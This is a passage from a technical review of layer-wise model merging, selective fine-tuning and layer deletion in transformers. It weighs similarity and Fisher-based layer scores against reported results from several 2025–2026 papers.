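| LEWIS, bounds 0.5 and 1 | 0.6240 | 0.3536 | 0.5389 |
| LEWIS, bounds 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.6262 | 0.3554 | 0.5346 |
| LEWIS, bounds 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.5390 | 0.3456 | 0.5408 |

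The best LEWIS merge on GSM8K solved 84 more of the 1,319 test problems than uniform TIES, a relative gain of 11.3%, but five fewer than MathCoder alone. With a lower bound of 0.3, LEWIS did worse than uniform TIES. The gains on MBPP are much smaller. The best improvement for Gemma-2b was 0.0046, which would be fewer than five problems even if the test used all 974 in the collection.

Chopra and colleagues chose the bounds empirically, and the pair that works best for Gemma-9b on this measure is the worst for the other two models. Someone using LEWIS on a new model would therefore have to try several pairs, which reduces the appeal of a method that needs no training.

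### Does the printed algorithm explain the results?

The LEWIS algorithm, as printed, would give almost every layer the same density. The layers' shares add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5, and the average across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B is only 0.03. With a lower bound of 0.5, at least 31 layers would get the same density as in the uniform baseline, and the whole gain on GSM8K would have to come from a single layer.

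The two pairs of bounds that start at 0.5 should also give identical merges, unless one layer has more than 80% of the total difference. The shares would be even smaller if each attention matrix and MLP counted as a separate layer, as some of the paper's other experiments suggest. But the two pairs' scores differ in all three models, so the code that produced the results probably stretches the shares to fill the range between the bounds, a step the algorithm does not include.

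Stretching would fix the densities but make the comparison with uniform TIES unfair. If the smallest share in the four-layer example becomes 0.5 and the largest 0.8, the densities are 0.50, 0.54, 0.59 and 0.80, and their average is 0.61. LEWIS would then keep more of the task vector than the baseline, which keeps half. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.8, the average would be 0.48.

The amount of the update kept could by itself explain much of the GSM8K result. Each merge combined a pretrained model with one fine-tuned model. The pretrained model's task vector is zero, so there were no conflicting signs to resolve, and TIES only trimmed the one update. On GSM8K, accuracy rises with the minimum density, from 0.49 when none of the update is kept to 0.54 at 0.3, 0.56 at a uniform 0.5, about 0.625 for LEWIS with a minimum of 0.5, and 0.63 when all of it is kept. Gemma-9b does not fit this pattern, since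 its best LEWIS merge had the lower minimum.

MathCoder's task vector may also contain more than the effects of mathematics training. Chopra and colleagues chose MathCoder because it shares Llama 3.1's architecture, but the work they cite for it dates from 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed. If their version started from an earlier Llama, subtracting Llama 3.1's weights would leave differences between the two base models in the task vector.

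In another experiment, they controlled the total amount kept more closely. For Gemma-2b, they kept the whole update in the layers with the highest LEWIS scores and 10% of it in the rest. When they kept the whole update in half of the layers, the average density was about 0.55, assuming layers of equal size, which is close to the baseline's 0.5. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 0.3508 to 0.3419, but the share solved within ten attempts rose from 0.3850 to 0.4052. This is some evidence that the ranking is useful, but comparing the highest-scoring half with the lowest-scoring half or a random half would have been more informative.

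The type of weight may matter more than the layer. Keeping the whole update in Gemma-2b's MLPs and 1% elsewhere scored 0.3410 at the first attempt. Keeping it in only one type of attention matrix scored between 0.2480 and 0.2709, below the pretrained model's 0.2746. However, MLPs contain far more weights than any one attention matrix, so this comparison doesn't keep the same number of weight updates for each type. Shao and Wu also found that one type of attention matrix accounted for much of the reasoning ability in a small Qwen model.

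### Other merging rules based on change

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, vary the strength of each layer's update instead of its density. Their method, ACM, estimates the mutual information between a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is how much knowing one set reduces uncertainty about the other. It then sets the layer's coefficient to

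λ = 1 / (1 + e^(tI))

where I is the mutual information and t is a setting. With a positive t, layers that changed more receive a larger share of their update.

They merged Qwen2.5-Math models, which give short answers, with DeepSeek reasoning models, which were trained from them and give long answers. With t at 0.7, ACM raised the average score of TIES from 54.8 to 55.8 for the 7-billion-weight models and from 39.1 to 43.3 for the 1.5-billion-weight models. The larger merged model's answers were 55% shorter than the reasoning model's. ACM also improved on the other baseline, which added task vectors with a fixed coefficient of 0.7. A uniform coefficient equal to ACM's average would have been a useful control, because Yao and colleagues also found that larger coefficients tend to give more accurate and longer answers.

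Their test on Llama-2 doesn't support the rule of giving more weight to the layers that change most. They merged the base model with one model for mathematics and one for code, and set t to −1.8, outside the range of −1 to 1 that they describe as practical. A negative t reverses the rule, so the layers that changed least receive the largest coefficients. The average score rose by only about 0.1 points, from 33.08 to 33.18 with simple addition and from 33.62 to 33.70 with TIES.

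Neither LEWIS nor ACM separates a layer's own change from the change it receives from earlier layers. *ES-Merging* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a method that is meant to do this. It measures the distance between the two models' activations at each layer and subtracts the distance at the layer before. The subtraction removes the change a layer receives, but not the amount the layer adds by amplifying it. In the earlier two-layer example, where only layer 1 had been fine-tuned, the change score was 0.20 after layer 1 and 0.45 after layer 2. Subtraction would assign 0.20 to layer 1 and 0.25 to layer 2, so layer 2 would still rank higher even though it had not been fine-tuned.

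Lee and colleagues merged three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that specialise in molecules, proteins and cells. For each layer, they compared the three models' scores and gave larger coefficients to the models with larger increases. They added a second set of coefficients for individual weights, based on how much each weight affected the activation distance.

Compared with plain averaging, the layer coefficients alone raised accuracy from 55.3% to 73.9% on predicting whether molecules inhibit certain liver enzymes, and from 78.9% to 85.2% on predicting drug effects on cells. But on interactions between molecules and proteins, their accuracy was 63.6%, slightly below the 64.5% from averaging. Using both sets of coefficients together did better than averaging on all of these tasks.

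They also tested directly whether their high-scoring layers mattered, which few merging studies do. Removing the molecule model's updates from the eight layers where its coefficient exceeded 0.8 cut accuracy on one enzyme task from 79.2% to 69.7%. This drop shows that those updates contributed to the merged model, but not that the score picked the most important layers. Showing that would also require removing the same model's updates from eight other layers and comparing the drops.

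Before-after differences can also be used to save computation. *QA-Merging* (2026) fine-tunes the merging coefficients only in the layers where two models diverge most. It averages the weights of the remaining layers and then corrects their hidden states.

### When redundancy means more adaptation

*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025) uses "redundancy" to mean how strongly the features within one layer's activations vary together. Buzzega and colleagues interpret high redundancy as a sign that the model has narrowed its representations to suit the task and so has moved further from the pretrained model. Their method gives layers with high redundancy more weight. This meaning of redundancy is almost the opposite of the one in a before-after redundancy score.

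Chain of Merges builds on an earlier method called RegMean, which looks for merged weights W that reproduce the outputs of all the fine-tuned layers as closely as possible:

minimise the sum over tasks i of ||W X_i − W_i X_i||²

RegMean merges a layer using W_i, the layer's weights in the model fine-tuned on task i, and X_i, the inputs that reach the layer on that task's data. The merged weights have an exact solution, so no training is needed. RegMean records X_i in the separate fine-tuned models, but the merged layer will receive different inputs because the layers below it have been merged too. Buzzega and colleagues found that this mismatch grows with depth.

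Chain of Merges works upward from the first layer. After merging a layer, it runs the data through the merged version and uses the outputs as inputs for merging the next layer. The merged layer and the fine-tuned layers therefore receive the same inputs, as in the earlier procedure for isolating a layer's own change, but a fine-tuned layer may respond oddly to inputs that don't occur in its own model. *CrossMean* (2026), a later merging method, distinguishes between inputs from the merged model and inputs from the fine-tuned models, and pairs the merged model's activations with those of the fine-tuned models.

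To measure redundancy, Chain of Merges scales each token's input vector to length 1, multiplies each pair of different features together, averages each product over tokens, and adds up the absolute values of these averages. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 0 because the two features are never active together. If both tokens have the vector (0.71, 0.71), the score is 0.5.

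Buzzega and colleagues tested recomputed inputs and redundancy weights separately. They merged models fine-tuned with LoRA on eight image-classification tasks, using two sizes of CLIP's image encoder, and on six language tasks, using Llama-3-8B. The figures give the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of what the separate fine-tuned models achieved.

| Inputs recomputed | Redundancy weights | Smaller image encoder | Larger image encoder | Llama-3-8B |
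|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.3 | 83.1 | 97.5 |
| Yes | No | 85.8 | 87.4 | 99.8 |
| No | Yes | 84.0 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 92.7 | 91.4 | 99.6 |

Redundancy weights helped a lot with images but not with language. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that the language tasks were too similar for their relative weights to matter. Recomputing the inputs helped in all three models.

They also found that fine-tuning had improved accuracy most on image tasks with higher average redundancy. But the scores were nearly the same when they used activations from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning can't have caused redundancy that was already present, so the score probably reflects how little the pretrained model's activations vary across a task's images. A collection of handwritten digits, for example, may activate the same features repeatedly. A high score could still be a good sign that a task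 will need a lot of adaptation, but it is weak evidence that a particular layer has adapted. They also averaged the scores over all layers before comparing them with accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show where the change occurs.

### Choosing layers before fine-tuning

Redundancy scores that can be calculated from the pretrained model would be especially useful for selective fine-tuning. A before-after score for a new task requires fine-tuning the model first, which leaves little computation to save. That extra run might still be worthwhile if the aim is to protect old abilities or to reuse the same choice of layers in many later training runs.

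A short trial run takes less compute. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* used one to rank layers by how much their weights changed. This assumes that the layers that change most early in training will also have changed most by the end. Another option is to forecast the change from gradients, but Billa's distance between training objectives predicts only how steeply change rises toward the output, not how much each layer will change.

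Two methods published in 2026 instead run the pretrained model on inputs from the new task and measure how similar each layer's output is to its input. Both add LoRA corrections to the layers with the lowest similarity and leave the others unchanged. The assumption is that a layer that changes its input a lot is a good place to adapt the model.

Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, calculate the CKA between each layer's input and output and train the half of the layers with the lowest CKA. They use one token per input, which is the last token in most language models and the classification token in BERT-type models.

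Ogawa and colleagues' measure doesn't work at the first layer of BERT-type models. The classification token has the same vector for every input before it reaches that layer, so centring turns all of those vectors into zeros. CKA is then zero, which always makes the first layer look like the best one to train. The researchers excluded that layer, though including it changed the average result by less than 0.2 points.

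The table compares training half of the layers with training all of them. The language models' scores are the percentages of problems solved in GSM8K and in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The scores for DeBERTa and RoBERTa are averages over GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Model | Test | Trainable weights, all / half | Score, all / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | GLUE | 1.33 / 0.66 million | 88.50 / 88.23 |
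| RoBERTa-base | GLUE | 0.30 / 0.15 million | 87.2 / 84.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 320 / 159 million | 42.85 / 47.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | HumanEval | 320 / 159 million | 18.35 / 21.77 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 335 / 167 million | 69.50 / 72.76 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 335 / 167 million | 43.78 / 48.20 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 400 / 200 million | 75.11 / 74.58 |
| Gemma-7B | HumanEval | 400 / 200 million | 53.70 / 51.56 |

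Training fewer layers apparently improved Llama-2 and Mistral, but Ogawa and colleagues took the scores for training all layers from earlier papers, so small differences in training or testing could account for part of the gap. For RoBERTa, training nine layers instead of six raised the average score by only 0.3 points, to 84.96, while the published figure for all twelve is 87.2. Training the remaining three layers seems unlikely to add more than two points, so the set-ups probably differed.

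They did run both versions themselves for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also takes images. Its accuracy on science questions was 79.49% with all layers of its language model trained and 79.26% with half of them trained. Training half the layers cut the trainable weights from 160 million to 80 million. On average, training only RoBERTa's selected layers was about 1.17 times as fast as training all its layers. The speed-up approached 1.4 times when all the selected layers were near the output.

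### Is similarity better than a simple choice of layers?

Calculating similarity scores to choose layers is worthwhile only if it works better than simpler ways of choosing the same number of layers. On GLUE with RoBERTa, Ogawa and colleagues' selection beat the first six layers by 2.5 points on average, the last six by 1.3, alternate layers by 0.4 and the middle six by only 0.2. The good result for the middle layers fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a middle block worked better than training the last block.

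Choosing layers by similarity did better than training the middle half in 13 of 24 comparisons, which covered the three larger language models, four tests and two training methods, LoRA and a variant called PiSSA. Its average advantage was about half a point. Most of that came from Mistral on HumanEval, where the similarity-based choice scored 48.20 and the middle layers 40.63. In Gemma-7B, the middle layers did better in five of the eight comparisons. Always training the middle half is therefore a strong alternative, though it may occasionally give a poor result.

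In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared choosing layers by similarity with choosing them at random, and measured how well the models kept their old abilities. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between its input and output at the last token, averaged over 100 inputs from the new task, and they added LoRA corrections to the layers that scored below 0.85. Ranking the layers with a single input gave nearly the same order as using 1,000 inputs (rank correlation 0.938).

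They trained four models on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics and three sets of commonsense questions. Each cell gives the average accuracy on mathematics, then on commonsense questions.

| Model | Before training | All layers | Random layers | Low-similarity layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
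| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

Training the low-similarity layers gave the best results on both measures in every model. It beat training randomly selected layers by 0.5 to 1.6 points on mathematics and by 1.4 to 7.7 points on commonsense questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the improvement in retention came from training fewer layers. Similarity-based selection scored 14.3 points higher than training every layer, and random selection achieved 12.9 points of that gain. Pang and colleagues don't report how much results varied across random selections, so it is hard to know how often one would do as well as similarity-based selection.

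The commonsense scores are also a doubtful measure of retention for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, which started at only 33.4% and 32.0%, when guessing would give about 28%. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on code instead, with corrections in all layers, its commonsense score nearly doubled to 61.7%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much common sense from code. Many of the answers were probably already encoded in the original model, but it did not give them in the form the test required. The results for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which started well above chance, are more informative.

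After training on code, the similarity-based choice again had the highest average in all four models. It beat training every layer by 0.1 to 1.6 points on code and by 1.2 to 6.2 points on commonsense questions. When training on mathematics, it took 10% to 30% less time and used 4% to 14% less memory than training all layers. Pang and colleagues do not report how many weights were trainable, and they did not test the last layers as an alternative. Ogawa and colleagues tested the last layers, but they did not test random layers or whether the models kept their old abilities.

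### Fisher sensitivity

Pang and colleagues justify their use of input-output similarity by comparing it with Fisher sensitivity, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. For each example x with correct response y, they calculate the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to every weight θ_j in a layer. The layer's score is

I_l = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_j)²

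over all the examples and weights. If a layer had only two weights, with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1 on a single example, its score would be (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05. A higher score means that changing the layer's weights by a given small amount tends to alter the probability of the correct response more.

Calculating these derivatives requires a backward pass through the model, which takes much more memory and computation than recording activations. Pang and colleagues therefore wanted a substitute that required less of both. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between a layer's input-output similarity and its Fisher sensitivity ranged from −0.76 to −0.91, so layers that changed their input more were usually more sensitive.

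They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a layer's Fisher sensitivity is at least A_l(1 − s_l), where s_l is its input-output similarity. This supports the idea that layers with lower similarity are more sensitive, but it doesn't guarantee that ranking layers by similarity also ranks them by sensitivity. The factor A_l differs between layers, and the bound is only a minimum, so a layer with high similarity could still be very sensitive.

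A layer with high sensitivity may still change little in training. Suppose a weight has a derivative of 1 on one example and −1 on another. Its Fisher score is 1, but its average gradient is 0 because the two derivatives cancel. The optimiser also affects how far each weight moves. Pang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with large gradients doesn't necessarily move further than one with small gradients.

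Sensitivity can even be a reason to change a layer less. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) keeps a smaller part of the update in layers where both the Fisher score and the task vector are large, because changes there could do the most damage to the original model. LEWIS might keep nearly all of the update in the same layers, because it is designed to preserve what fine-tuning added.

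Ogawa and colleagues' results also make it less likely that similarity works because it approximates Fisher sensitivity. They compared their method with an earlier one that chooses layers by Fisher scores gathered during training. With half of DeBERTa's layers trained, the Fisher-based choice averaged 80.82 on GLUE and the similarity-based choice averaged 88.23. In RoBERTa the gap was only about half a point, at 84.16 against 84.70. If similarity worked because it approximates Fisher sensitivity, choosing layers directly by Fisher scores should work at least as well. However, the models and the score calculation differed from those of Pang and colleagues, so the results don't directly contradict theirs.

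### Do the chosen layers match those that change most?

Neither Ogawa and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues checked whether the layers they chose are the ones that change most when the whole model is trained. Both groups calculated similarity in the pretrained model, then judged their choice of layers by the accuracy of the partly trained model. We therefore can't conclude from their results that input-output similarity predicts before-after similarity.

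The two measures probably agree only in part. In the Llama models that Pang and colleagues studied, Fisher sensitivity was generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again in the last few. Input-output similarity tended to follow the opposite pattern, so a similarity threshold would favour layers at both ends of the network. A before-after score would select many of the same final layers but leave out the early ones, which usually change least in full fine-tuning.

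The early layers may nevertheless be worth training. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divided Llama-3-8B-Instruct into blocks, partly by input-output similarity. They then measured how much accuracy fell when they stored one block's weights at low precision, and when they stored the weights of every other block at low precision instead. Based on the results, they trained only the first two of 32 layers for GSM8K. This gave 73.96% accuracy with 10.5 million trainable weights, compared with 67.76% and 167.8 million when they put LoRA corrections in every layer.

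The precision test was not a very reliable guide to that choice, because the first block's combined score was only about one point higher than the next best, while individual results varied by around two points between runs. Training also did not always help. On the same problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score fell from 78.85% to 74.53% with all layers trained and to 75.78% with the selected ones. Even so, the Llama result shows that the layers a before-after score would normally rank as most redundant can be excellent ones to train.

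One full fine-tuning run per model would be enough to compare the two measures directly. The run should use the same learning rate in every layer, and the comparison should count only each layer's own change. Researchers could compare the resulting ranking with the one from input-output similarity. Where the rankings disagree, researchers could train the same number of layers from each, along with the middle layers and several random sets, and test the models on both the new task and their old abilities.

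## Deleting layers in language and vision transformers

Deleting the wrong layer can ruin a model, while a poor choice of layers to train only lowers accuracy somewhat. Most deletion methods rank layers by the similarity between their input and output, because removing a layer that leaves its input unchanged has no effect. Real layers always change their input at least a little, so these methods also assume that a small change matters little. High similarity between a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning does not guarantee that the layer can be removed without loss.

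### Block Influence

Men and colleagues named their score Block Influence (BI). It is one minus a layer's input-output similarity:

BI_l = 1 − average of cos(h_(l-1), h_l)

The average covers every token in the probe set. Their method, ShortGPT, has four steps:

1. Run the model on unlabelled text, in their case passages from books.
2. Record the hidden states entering and leaving each layer, and calculate its BI.
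3. Sort the layers from lowest BI to highest.
4. Delete as many as desired from the low end, all at once.

They tested this without retraining. The table shows scores on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and XSum (summarising news articles).

| Test | Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 layers deleted | Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
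| HellaSwag | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74.78 | 66.64 |
| XSum | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.78 | 41.24 | 55.14 | 50.53 |

The smaller model kept 86% of the original model's average score, but that figure overstates how much ability it kept. The original model did no better than guessing on two of the 13 tests, so deleting layers could hardly lower its scores there. The smaller model also became almost unable to write summaries. Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a model generates a long answer.

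Deleting layers can also make a model much worse at predicting text without lowering its multiple-choice score. In a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision, deleting nine layers left the MMLU score almost unchanged (43.17 before, 43.35 after) but raised perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, from 8.03 to 40.78. The deletion made the model run 1.19 times as fast.

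The last layer is a special case. Deleting it alone raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Nearly all the damage came from losing its MLP, which Men and colleagues think effectively works as part of the output head.

### Deleting a block of neighbouring layers

Scoring layers one at a time ignores how their changes combine. Suppose each of ten neighbouring layers rotates the hidden state by 5 degrees, which gives each an input-output similarity of 0.996. If they all rotate it in the same direction, the state ends up 50 degrees from where it started, with a similarity of 0.64. If they alternate between two opposite rotations, the state ends up where it began, even though each layer's BI is the same as in the first case.

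Gromov and colleagues therefore measure the change across a whole block:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, n.
2. For each possible block of n consecutive layers, measure the angle between the hidden states entering and leaving it, at the last token of each text, and average over texts.
3. Delete the block with the smallest average angle.
4. Optionally, "heal" the model with a short round of LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

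With healing, MMLU accuracy in the Llama-2 models held up until about half the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came with about 35% of layers removed in Mistral-7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Reasoning was more fragile, and Llama-2-70B's scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K's mathematics problems began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers store much of a model's knowledge and the deeper ones are needed for reasoning.

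They also had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again held up at first. So generating a long answer was not enough to cause the early decline, at least in a model of that size.

Much of the benefit of measuring similarity disappeared after healing. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, which requires no measurements. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell quickly toward chance before healing, but afterward it was close to the accuracy they got by choosing the block by similarity.

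Newer models can lose more accuracy when layers are deleted without healing. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its accuracy over nine tests. Deleting the seven layers with the lowest BI reduced the average from 67.8% to 57.1%, and deleting nine reduced it to 41.3%. With a method that deletes one continuous block, the average was 42.6% after seven layers and 52.0% after nine, so the choice of layers can matter more than the number deleted.

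Yun and colleagues' method compares every layer with every other, groups similar layers and spreads the deletions across the groups. It beat BI by only 0.1 points with seven layers deleted from Llama-3.1-8B. The lead was larger, at 2.3 points, with 11 of 40 layers deleted from Qwen3-14B, perhaps because Qwen3's layers resemble one another across more of the network.

The best choice also depends on what the model has to preserve. Ranking layers by their effect on perplexity kept Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity at 18.6, compared with 42.0 for Yun and colleagues' method, but accuracy was almost eight points lower than with their method. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites another study, of Llama and Qwen models, where the set of layers that looked redundant changed substantially with the objective used to find them.

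### A tiny change can be indispensable

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that the layer with the lowest BI can be the one whose deletion does the most damage. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any positive BI, however small, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and in which one layer has that BI and every other layer has a higher one. Deleting the layer with the lowest BI makes every answer wrong. They call one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output the "cosine-similarity score", so a low score means that the input and output are similar.

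A simplified version of their proof uses only three numbers per token. Suppose the correct answer is always A, and the output head outputs A if the first number is larger than the second and B otherwise. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to the first number and subtracts 100 from the third.

| | Full model | Without layer 2 | Layer's input-output similarity |
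|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99995 |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Answer | A | B | |

Layer 2 changes the state slightly, and layer 3 amplifies that change into the number that determines the answer. Layer 1 rotates the state by almost 90 degrees, but it only changes a number that the output head doesn't use. Deleting layer 1 would leave the answer at A, so the similarity ranking puts layers 1 and 2 in the wrong order.

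The theorem shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that both ingredients are plausible in real models, because later layers can amplify earlier edits and much of what a model computes is irrelevant to a given task.

To test BI, they deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, leaving out the first two and last two, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. If BI is a good guide, deleting layers with a higher BI should reduce accuracy more, which would give a strong negative correlation between BI and the change in accuracy. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squared, these show that BI accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. Including the outermost layers might have raised these figures, but those layers are easy to recognise as important without a similarity score.

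BI gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers, an exact match is a strict standard, and a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Hinostroza and colleagues also counted the more serious errors separately, and these occurred in 53.6% of cases.

OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest example. It has a low BI, yet deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and lowered it to the level of guessing on a set of difficult science questions. This is the pattern the theorem describes, but the experiment doesn't show whether later layers amplify layer 16's update or depend on it in some other way.

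### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose deleting each layer in turn and measuring what happens. They define a layer's relevance as

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If accuracy falls below chance, the formula treats it as equal to chance. On a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%, a layer whose removal lowers accuracy from 65% to 45% has a relevance of 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

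Relevance varied much more between tasks than BI did. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematics but by 1% on code. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and lowered it by 6% on code.

A layer's relevance also depended on which other layers remained. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted the eight least relevant layers of Mistral all at once, accuracy on mathematics was 0.22. When they deleted one layer at a time and remeasured the rest after each deletion, it was 0.44.

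They used this one-at-a-time procedure to remove a quarter of Llama-3-8B, without healing. The table gives the pruned model's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The full model averaged 70.0%.

| Data used to choose the layers | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by input-output similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Each test's own training data | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A mixture from all eight tests | 65.0% | 60.1% |
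| General web text | 50.2% | 59.7% |

Measured accuracy is the better guide only if the probe set resembles the model's eventual use. When the training data came from a single test, the average ranged from 56.3% to 63.2%, depending on the test.

Choosing layers by accuracy is also much slower than choosing them by similarity. One pass over the probe set gives the similarity of every layer, but measuring accuracy takes a separate pass for each layer. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B took an average of 4.6 hours by accuracy and under nine minutes by similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of Llama-3-70B by accuracy would take 1 to 8.5 days on two high-end processors.

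Their results cast some doubt on the idea that reasoning needs nearly every layer. When they chose which layers to delete by accuracy, Llama-3-8B still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone. GSM8K scores declined little after the first two deletions. With a quarter of the layers deleted, choosing by accuracy did only modestly better on HellaSwag than choosing by similarity, 71.5% compared with 69.5%.

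### Comparisons with random deletion

A good score after deletion doesn't prove that the ranking worked, because the model may have redundant layers almost anywhere. To check this, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted the same number of layers at random from Llama-3-8B, using five random selections. The figures are average accuracies on the same eight tests.

| Layers deleted | Chosen by accuracy | By input-output similarity | At random |
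|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, no healing | 67.5% | 59.5% | 37.5% |
| 25%, healed | 73.2% | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| 50%, healed | 60.9% | 53.6% | 46.9% |

Selecting layers by similarity was clearly better than selecting them at random. But the gap without healing may be exaggerated, because the random selections averaged only 44.7% on a two-option test, where guessing gives 50%. Some of those runs may have failed outright.

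After healing, choosing layers by similarity worked almost as well as choosing them by measured accuracy when a quarter of the layers were deleted, but not when half were. Healing here meant training on each test's own training data. This taught the model the task as well as repairing the damage, which is why some healed models beat the full model.

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared three other representation-based rules with random deletion. One rule deletes layers that barely move or bend the main directions along which activations vary. Another deletes layers that leave each text with the same nearest neighbours. The third deletes layers that already group texts much as the final layer does. Four of their five models turn text into vectors for search and classification, and the fifth is Mistral-7B. They kept the first and last three layers of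 each model, deleted a share of the rest without healing, and tested the models on three tasks. The table shows the average relative change in score.

| Rule | 5% deleted | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −4.8% | −4.1% | −5.9% | −12.1% |
| Deepest unprotected layers | −6.7% | −11.8% | −14.8% | −13.1% |
| Main directions barely change | −2.1% | −8.8% | −19.6% | −21.3% |
| Neighbours stay the same | −9.5% | −14.9% | −15.1% | −15.5% |
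| Groups resemble the final layer's | −5.1% | −7.0% | −2.4% | −6.1% |

The two rules based on small changes between neighbouring layers did worse than random deletion at deletion rates of 10% and above. Comparing each layer with the final one worked better at 15% and 20%. None of the rules uses cosine similarity between input and output, so these results don't test BI directly. The averages are also noisy, since they cover only 15 combinations of model and task, and some rules appear to do less damage at higher deletion rates. Jiang and colleagues note that the rules were hard to tell apart from random deletion, particularly for language models.

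### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token, so the same scores apply. The positions of redundant layers are less predictable than in language models, where studies usually find these layers in the middle and later parts of the network. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, the pattern in vision models varies with architecture, training method and size.

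In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) compared five models: ViT-Base and DeiT-Base with 12 layers each, SwinV2 and DINOv3 with 24 each, and DINOv2 with 40. They measured input-output similarity on 512 unlabelled photographs. They then deleted whole layers, only attention components, only MLPs, or whichever attention components and MLPs had the highest similarity.

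They first tested four of the models on ImageNet without any retraining. Deleting one layer lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by seven points, and deleting four lowered it to 3.3%. DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its accuracy after ten layers were deleted. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, and it tolerated about twice as many deletions, so depth alone does not explain the differences between models.

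Deleting ten whole layers from DINOv2 reduced its accuracy less than deleting only ten attention components, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or only ten MLPs, which left 89.5%. Viespoli and Nanni call this counterintuitive. It may happen because the attention and MLP updates in a layer partly cancel out. Whole-layer similarity would reflect this cancellation, but separate scores for the two parts would not.

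They also trained a new output layer for each of 12 smaller image collections, including plankton, tree bark and medical images, while leaving the rest of the network frozen. They did not include DeiT in this test. With eight layers deleted, DINOv2's accuracy was statistically equivalent to the full model's, within a margin of two points, but DINOv3's average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 57.1%. DINOv3 learned from a much larger model, and Viespoli and Nanni suggest that compressing so much into a smaller network may leave little spare capacity.

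Some shortened models beat the full ones, but not always because deletion improved them. On a set of breast-cancer images with only 192 training examples, the full DINOv2 model scored 41.7% because its new output layer learned to give the same answer for every image. With eight MLPs deleted, the model scored 85.0%. This failed baseline inflates DINOv2's average gains, but the improvement from deleting MLPs remained statistically significant without it.

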